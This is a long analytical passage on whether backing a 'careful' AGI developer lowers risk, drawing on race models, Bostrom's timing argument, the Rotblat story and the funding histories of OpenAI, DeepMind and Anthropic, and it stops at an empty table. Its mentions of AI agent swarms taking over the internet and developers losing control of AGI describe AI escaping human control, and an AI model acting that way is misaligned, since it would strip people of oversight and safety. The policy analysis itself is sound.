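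*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government project that put safety before speed could have the same effect.

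One lab's restraint may have only a modest effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Gan chose the numbers so that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Binding all three labs to the same low share would lower it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the possible reduction.

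Rivals can even speed up in response to a small amount of restraint. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the others slow down if the prize is more than 3 times that amount and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the threshold is 8 times that amount.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports results broadly in line with the more pessimistic models. Participants became more likely to act unsafely once a competitor had done so, even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. Falling behind also made them more likely to act unsafely. If companies behave similarly, a careful project that overtakes a careless one may make it even less careful. But a simplified game is weak evidence about what a company's managers would do.

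### Subsidising the more careful developer

Jensen and his co-authors studied which developer an outsider should help. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which helps them win. A subsidy makes computing power cheaper for one developer. The researchers computed the equilibria numerically, so their results hold for the many cases they tried but are not proven in general.

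A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because the other developers can no longer compete and the subsidized one has the resources both to win and to be safe. But a moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, cheaper computing power lowers safety at first, because performance grows faster than safety. Few private donors could afford to give a large developer enough to get past that stage.

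Whether a donor should help the more careful developer depends partly on why that developer is careful. Suppose it thinks safety takes a lot of work, while its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy. If their beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the careful developer is better than helping its competitor. If their beliefs differ only slightly, helping the careful developer often lowers safety. If every developer can cause a disaster, helping the careful one isn't guaranteed to be better even when their beliefs differ greatly.

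A developer may instead be careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the *less* careful developer was then better. Helping the careful one puts pressure on its competitor, which is more inclined to respond by cutting safety. Helping the less careful developer relieves that pressure, and the careful one won't give up much safety to keep up. This only compares subsidising one developer with subsidising the other, and subsidising neither is sometimes better.

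They also looked at developers who differ in how well they turn computing power into performance. When better performance makes safety much harder, helping the weaker developer narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners, so helping the stronger one is better. This fits the 2013 result about narrow leads. But when performance and safety go together, helping the weaker developer can be better, because a developer that falls too far behind has to cut corners to compete.

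These developers all value safety only because a disaster would lose them money or the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. A small non-profit might care purely about safety, but a company with investors probably wouldn't.

### Does every extra rival make things worse?

Supporting an existing project doesn't add a competitor, but founding a new one does. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote less of it to safety and more to speed. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

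Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion for more than two rivals. In his model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so anyone stricter gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer. In equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same level, which depends only on the player who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. A careful newcomer has to match that level or accept a lower chance of winning.

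A player's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology raised to a power α. With two players, one whose technology is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time at α = 3 and 95% of the time at α = 30. If every player thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the safest equilibrium for two players in Polborn's numerical example has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe at α = 3 and a 42% chance at α = 30. With five players, the figures are 4.5% and 32%. The risk is lower because extra rivals make it less likely that a little more strength will decide who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for each player as before.

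The models give different results partly because they represent the danger differently. In Gan's main version, each of N labs contributes one Nth of the danger, so as the number of labs grows, each takes less of the danger into account when deciding how fast to go. In Polborn's, any player who goes too far brings the full catastrophe on itself. When Gan instead kept the danger from each lab fixed, an extra lab could lead the others to slow down. The total risk still rose in every case as the number of labs went from one to five, because there were more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

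Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge in most situations. For a founder who already plans to start a careful project, joining an existing one may therefore be safer, provided that the founder remains as careful after joining.

### Racing at a loss

Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, and a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm. A firm that builds AGI first can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If a rival builds it first, the firm can expect 0.6 × −10 = −6. The firm therefore has a reason to race, because it expects to be 4 better off if it wins than if it loses.

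In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, backing a careful project makes its rivals less careful when the market is above a critical size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at that same size. According to the University of Chicago article, extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms. Helping the whole industry could therefore be harmful when there are many.

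If a catastrophe is worth −20 instead of −10, being first is worth −8 and losing is worth −12. The difference is still 4, so the greater danger gives nobody a reason to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms race at a loss, and in its model a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Making developers pay for unsafe deployment, or share the prize, weakens the incentive to race. For a donor, a company's decision to keep racing is therefore weak evidence that its managers expect a good result.

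Fudenberg and Koh found that a high risk of catastrophe can stop firms from racing if they can watch and respond to each other. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger begins once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level with each other can't sustain joint restraint. At intermediate risk, the firms can end up either racing or pacing each other, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium.

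Suppose racing side by side would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms slow down to match safety knowledge, they give up half of that growth, or 10% a year. Restraint is then better for both only if racing carries more than about a 10% annual risk of catastrophe. Even then, each firm may be tempted to race ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which gives donors another reason to fund safety research.

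The two results differ because stopping has different effects in each case. In the example with the 60% risk, the rival's AGI is just as dangerous whatever the firm does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses lowers the danger if it was leading, and its rival may pause too.

### Helping every project at once

A donor can avoid strengthening any one competitor by paying for safety methods that all of them can use. Rivals may then move faster, which would cancel part of the safety gain. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same share of their work on safety. Because they race harder, the chance falls only to 66%. Larger improvements lose between a quarter and a third of their benefit in this way. The estimates of what a donor could achieve by making rivals safer should therefore come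 down somewhat.

Getting every lab to use more of its computing power for safety has a similar problem. In the model, if all three labs raise that share from 5% to 25%, they also race faster, though the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to adopt safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can make development safer but doesn't slow the race.

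Despite Wei Dai's worry, labs might slow down if they all published every discovery about capability at once. No lab could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would keep under a binding common rule. This requires every lab to take part, because a project that publishes alone helps its rivals and gets nothing back. Even with wide participation, foreign rivals could read the discoveries, and labs could keep their best ones private.

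### When support lowers the total risk

Support is most likely to lower the total risk if the project already has a clear lead and is much more careful than its rivals, and if those rivals wouldn't much mind it succeeding. It is most likely to raise the risk if it creates a new competitor, or if it helps a slightly more careful project get close to the leader when a small lead can decide the race. Narrowing the gap is less dangerous if safer systems also tend to perform better.

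Outsiders can see whether they are founding a project or funding an existing one, and they can count the serious rivals. They can compare released models to estimate who is ahead, but a company's best internal model may be well beyond anything it has released. Companies could let outsiders check how much computing power they spend on safety. Without such checks, a donor has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

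Rivals' attitudes are harder to judge. When several company heads call for a joint slowdown, they may be willing to accept a competitor's success or may just want relief from the pressure to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita has made the second point about companies that call for regulation. Nobody can observe in advance how decisive a small lead will be, or whether a project that comes second could still cause a catastrophe. There is some evidence on the trade-off between performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger. That finding dates from 2022 and may not hold for AGI.

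A rival's reaction is visible only afterwards, if at all. A company that shortens its safety tests after a competitor's release may have other reasons for doing so. Even a drop of half a percentage point in the rivals' chance of a safe outcome can matter, but no one can measure that chance nearly so precisely.

A very small team is unlikely to provoke such a reaction, because its rivals have little reason to fear losing to it. But its published research can still help them.

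## Would someone less careful build AGI anyway?

The premise that someone less careful would otherwise build AGI combines three claims that each need their own evidence: someone would still build it if the supported project stopped, it would arrive about as soon, and its builder would be less careful.

A company can have good reason to continue without being certain that a rival would build AGI if it stopped. Suppose the company is sure to be first if it continues, with a 60% chance of a safe outcome. Suppose also that a safe outcome is worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a world without AGI 80. Continuing is then worth 60. If the company stops, a rival with a 50% chance of a safe outcome builds AGI with probability q, so stopping is worth 50q + 80(1 − q). The two are equal when q is two-thirds, so the company should continue only if it thinks a rival is at least that likely to build AGI. For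 someone who values a world without AGI at 60 or less, continuing is at least as good as stopping whatever the rival does.

The argument also depends on how much later the rival would finish. Suppose a rival is certain to build AGI but would take five years longer, and each year of safety research adds two percentage points to its chance of a safe outcome. By then the rival has also reached 60%, and the company has lost its reason to continue. But if the company leads by only three months, dropping out can't delay AGI for long, and at the same rate of progress the rival's chance rises by only half a point.

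### The bomb that Germany didn't build

The fullest historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Liverpool in 1939 for a year's research with James Chadwick. He already suspected that an atomic bomb was possible, but he didn't want to work on one. He told his story to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In August 1939 he showed his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found nothing wrong with them but said he would not do such work himself. The war began days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool, and Poland fell within weeks. He then set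 aside his scruples and proposed bomb research to Chadwick. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one, and said that fear of the Germans was his only reason for taking part.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in January 1944. The size of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could manage anything similar while fighting a war. In *Rotblat Account*, he also recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front.

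Rotblat still didn't leave. *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life, quotes his explanation that the Germans might find a shortcut. In October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, Germany was not working on a bomb. (Sherwin was surprised by the date, because direct evidence came only in December, but Rotblat was sure of the date.) Rotblat asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

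Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The remaining scientists tested the bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

Rotblat asked why colleagues who had joined because of Germany didn't leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. Some agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. By Rotblat's account, these groups were a minority, and most scientists were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

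Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Even a modest chance of one might have justified starting work on an Allied bomb, given what Hitler could have done with his. The trouble came later, when the scientists could have checked whether Germany was still building one and acted on the answer. Few of them had access to the intelligence that Rotblat got from Chadwick, and the security officers made sure he didn't pass it on. They had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Even after he showed it was false, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the project. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, who was still in Poland.

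By that time the project also had other reasons to go on. Groves was thinking about the Soviets, others were thinking about Japan, and thousands of people had jobs on the project. A donor who backs an AGI project out of fear of a rival could ask beforehand what the project would do if that rival turned out to be far behind. If it would carry on as before, the rival isn't the real reason for the project.

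Rotblat's departure didn't stop or noticeably delay the bomb. Any one of his colleagues could have said truthfully that the work would continue without them. But it might have been delayed if everyone who had joined because of Germany had left together. The same is true of an AI company's employees and investors today.

The analogy fails in several ways. The Allies had to guess how far Germany's secret programme had got, but today's AI companies sell their models to the public, so Anthropic's competitors clearly exist. A government could still overestimate another country's secret programme. People feared a German bomb because of what the Nazis would deliberately do with it, whereas the main fear about a careless rival's AGI is that its builder won't be able to control it. The careful project could lose control of its AGI too. Rotblat wanted an American bomb as a deterrent, so it could be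 useful even if Germany built one first, but a second AGI can't deter the first if the first settles what happens afterwards.

### Could the world hold AGI back?

A technology's profitability doesn't guarantee that somebody will build it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed down or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. A technology can also be delayed when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

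Most of these are delays, so they count more against the claim that AGI would arrive about as soon anyway than against the claim that somebody would build it at all. AI also now has several very rich companies close to the front, which Grace's examples lack. Her essay came out in December 2022, before most of the money came into AI.

In her other argument, Grace compares the incentives in three games in which two players each decide whether to build AGI. In an arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so building is better whatever the other does. In a "suicide race", both players lose 10 units if anyone builds, so neither has a reason to. The third game has a 50% chance of turning out like the arms race and a 50% chance of turning out like the suicide race. If the other player holds back, building is worth −1 on average and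 holding back is worth 0. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 on average and holding back −10. Each player therefore does better by making the same choice as the other.

The same payoffs can be worked out for any chance of destruction. Below 45%, a player should build whatever the other does. Above 90%, a player should never build. Anywhere in between, it is stable for both to build and equally stable for neither to. Two players in that range might build only because each expects the other to, and the belief that someone else will do it anyway then makes itself true. (The cutoffs depend on Grace's payoffs, which she made up for illustration.)

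She also tried a more detailed model with a much safer technology. In it, unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the competitor put all its effort into speed. A player's best choice was still to work only on safety, even though this cut its chance of being first from 50% to zero, because the competitor got half the benefit of its safety work.

Yudkowsky, who once wanted the Singularity Institute to build AGI if necessary, now wants nobody to build it for a very long time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They regard disaster as almost certain with present methods, so they see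 hardly any difference in safety between a careful company and a careless one.

In September 2026, the heads of the companies that are racing called for a slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports on an essay in which Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities progress had to slow so that safety work could keep up. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions a petition to the US government by more than 1,000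 AI workers.

Each of these companies is the "someone else" who would build AGI if the others stopped. If their leaders meant what they wrote, the main obstacle is that none of them wants to stop first, as in the middle range of Grace's game. But it is easy to agree in public, and Anthropic has told investors nothing to suggest that it will slow down alone.

Sceptics doubt that a slowdown would reach the most reckless developers. Grace summarises an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that campaigning for caution mostly slows the United States and its friendliest companies, which lets reckless developers finish first. She also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. On international rivalry, she replies that if America would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an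 excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or to military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

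Alexander's worry is most serious if only careful developers pause. A rule that binds every leading company in a country removes much of the worry about domestic competitors, but not about foreign ones. A treaty between the United States and China would address more of it, if each could check on the other. Bostrom suggests that if neither country were ahead, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres were idle.

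### What a delay costs in lives

Even if a delay works, people will keep dying during it. About 170,000 die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of that happening, launching lengthens the average life when

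(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Under the absolute rule, any risk below about 97% would be acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In practice one can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Bostrom's formula for the delay implies that one should launch once the risk has fallen to

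(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks (about 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). This gives a threshold of 18.6%, the risk at which another year of research would save about as many lives as would be lost by waiting. If research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold would be 69%, because waiting would do little to make the launch safer.

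These results depend heavily on ethical assumptions. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, in this case counting only people who already exist, and says that counting future generations could change which timing is best. Someone who cares about everyone who might live over the next million years would accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity, because the model adds up expected years of life. Many people would think losing everyone was worse, since nobody would be left to carry anything on.

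The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, because a constant death rate at that level gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, the threshold falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and a project that starts at a 20% risk should wait years instead of eight months. The real rate would rise as today's population aged, so 6% is somewhat too strict for a long delay.

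The difference matters for a donor whose support would bring AGI forward. In an earlier example, getting AGI six months sooner lowered every project's chance of a safe outcome by half a percentage point, from a little over 50%. At Bostrom's death rate, about 1.25% of people die in six months, and an earlier AGI would save roughly half of them, slightly more than the half point lost. At the real rate, only about 0.4% die and an earlier AGI would save about 0.2%, so the earlier date isn't worth the extra risk even if only people alive today count.

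Bostrom's practical advice is to move quickly towards AGI and be ready to pause just before deploying it fully. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to speed up their work, so each month of pause would add more safety than a month spent waiting now. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. This is a reason to want a careful company in front. But in his models the best pause at that stage often lasts from months to a few years, and he estimates the leader's current advantage at only a few months.

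### The Accord and the size of the lead

Two weeks after the calls for a slowdown, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems.

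The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. If the auditors are strict, the least careful signatories may improve, which would narrow the safety gap between the companies and weaken the case for backing the most careful company. But strict audits would not make AGI less likely, and they probably wouldn't delay it much.

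The public might accept stronger measures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. But the administration backs a rapid expansion of data centres.

The Accord leaves room for stricter rules later, in what Basu calls a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". If a law stopped only Anthropic, a competitor would take its place, but a law that stopped all the leading American companies would leave mainly foreign developers and smaller American ones, which would need time to catch up.

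Without such a law, any one of the leading developers could drop out without delaying AGI much, because the others are close behind or level with it. Bostrom thought it unclear which developer was ahead, and rivals would soon make up a lead of a few months. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would remain, and some of Anthropic's staff and customers would probably move to them.

A leading company has good grounds for saying that if it alone dropped out, someone else would build AGI about as soon. Those grounds are weaker if an agreement or a law also stopped its main rivals. Even if it dropped out alone, the next company in line would take its place, and that company may not be the most reckless one. Anthropic's replacement would probably be OpenAI or Google, so its case for continuing depends on how much less careful those two are.

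## Have projects backed on this argument been more careful?

OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, the most likely replacements for Anthropic, both had early backers who were worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he thought the technology was a threat. Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI so that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would not build AGI first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention. So people have twice used the argument to start a project to compete with one that somebody had earlier backed for its caution.

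### Someone other than Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains a May 2015 email to Musk from Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

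Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google. Musk was more explicit in February 2016, when he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That worry is about who would control AGI, and it doesn't show that DeepMind was more likely to lose control of it. Someone who shared it could have backed OpenAI even if the two projects were equally careful. But in the race models, strong dislike of a rival's success ("enmity") leads teams to cut corners.

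Musk gave OpenAI money and public support. He told co-founder Greg Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Altman had told him that public support alone would probably help with recruiting.

OpenAI was competing hard before it had done any research. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That may be sensible advice for a company already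 in a race, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to enter one. In the earlier example, a company should continue only if it thinks a rival is at least two-thirds likely to build AGI in its absence, so a company that overestimates its rivals on principle will continue too often.

The founders did plan some safeguards. Altman wanted bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. They also planned to share their research widely, and in January 2016 someone warned Musk that this could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, accepted part of the warning. He agreed that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, open research could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but should share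 everything for the time being because doing so helped with recruitment.

The draft launch announcement described OpenAI as a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Before the launch, Musk suggested in an email, which OpenAI later published, that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. By September 2016 Altman was discussing a deal in which Microsoft would provide $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. OpenAI later took on investors who expected a return, so it lost the independence its founders had advertised.

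### A board seat for $30 million

Holden Karnofsky had argued against funding the Singularity Institute, but he later supported OpenAI. By 2017 he was running Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's main published reason for supporting OpenAI was the chance to influence it, though it also thought general support would probably do some good. Its published reasons don't include a less careful rival that OpenAI had to beat. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important and to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy already considered OpenAI one of the two organisations that best combined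 top researchers, progress at the front of the field and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. This fits Karnofsky's earlier view that the Institute was poorly suited to its task.

Open Philanthropy wanted to raise OpenAI's chance of a safe outcome if it was first, more than its chance of being first. Suppose OpenAI had a 20% chance of being first, and Karnofsky's influence raised its chance of a safe outcome in that case by one percentage point. The overall chance of a safe outcome would rise by 0.2 points. The money might also have helped OpenAI go faster, but even if it raised OpenAI's chance of being first by half a point, and OpenAI was 10 points less safe than the rivals it displaced, the loss would be only 0.05 points. The grant was therefore a reasonable bet if the influence was real and lasted.

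In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman thought that most of OpenAI's and DeepMind's work was probably not highly relevant to superintelligence. If so, presenting it as a route to safe superintelligence would draw money and attention away from groups such as MIRI that studied the problem directly. Open Philanthropy turned out to be right about how important OpenAI would become. But that makes the question of influence more pressing, because a large mistake does more harm at an important company than at an irrelevant one.

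Open Philanthropy was also very close to the people it was assessing. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped him understand OpenAI better than other donors did, but they also made it harder for him to judge it impartially. Before renewing the grant, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether OpenAI was doing a significant amount to reduce risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it do so.

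Within a few years the Amodeis had left to start Anthropic. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board by November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One researcher who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of the company's leaders. He resigned, and then found that OpenAI expected departing staff to sign secret agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the agreements after they became public.

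Karnofsky may still have used his board seat to prevent mistakes that outsiders never heard about. But influence over a company in 2017 does little for AGI safety if it is gone by the time the company builds AGI. If it had a one in four chance of lasting that long, the gain in the example falls from 0.2 points to 0.05, and the possible harm from extra speed cancels it.

### Replacing other investors

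Tallinn applied the argument to investors, telling the news site Semafor in 2023, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He already had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He thought it was good to have a company focused on safety, but said "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up.

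He has since argued that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. If he's right, his investment did little either to speed up the race or to put a careful company ahead. Its value then depends on what he did that another investor wouldn't have.

One difference is that Tallinn's policy, as he describes it, is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks his donations matter most if AI progresses quickly, but he accepts that shares in a private company are hard to sell. If AGI arrives soon, he may not be able to spend the money in time.

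Tallinn also lent the company his reputation. He found it plausible, though not clear, that having investors known for their concern about AI helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, who had argued against the Singularity Institute's plan, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and getting involved in work he thought increased the risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. A venture capital firm could have replaced Tallinn's money more easily than his endorsement, so if supporting Anthropic was a mistake, the endorsement may have done more harm.

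Tallinn could also try to influence Anthropic from inside. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's former director, instead of taking one himself. But in 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Anthropic said it didn't sign petitions. He still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

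In 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said AI companies were in a "cutthroat" race and that he had less influence at Anthropic as the company grew. He approved of its decision to delay releasing Mythos, a very capable model, but had played no direct part in it. Backers like Tallinn and Karnofsky have the most influence when a project is young and the least when it is close to building something dangerous.

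### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic gave a different reason for its own existence. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mainly argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Some serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will also need access to them to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Without a company like Anthropic, then, the most careful researchers might have to work on models far behind the most capable ones.

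This argument only requires a company to be close enough to the front to study current dangers, so someone could accept it while doubting that Anthropic would ever win. Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing it to the public. By the time it began to deploy Claude, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

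By 2026 Anthropic was putting the race argument first. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that makes sense if powerful AI is coming regardless. The race and research arguments support each other, but they require different evidence. One can judge the research argument by looking at the safety methods Anthropic has discovered and whether other companies use them, while judging the bet requires knowing how careful the other developers would be without Anthropic.

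Staying at the frontier also costs far more than it did in 2022, so Anthropic needs customers and investors. The more it needs them, the harder it is for the company to stop when that would be safest.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

In 2023 Anthropic began publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. This rule was close to absolute, because the required level of safety didn't depend on what rivals did.

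Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, and that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safety measures, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own.

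It does promise to act differently in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, defined as models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose arrival has coincided with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
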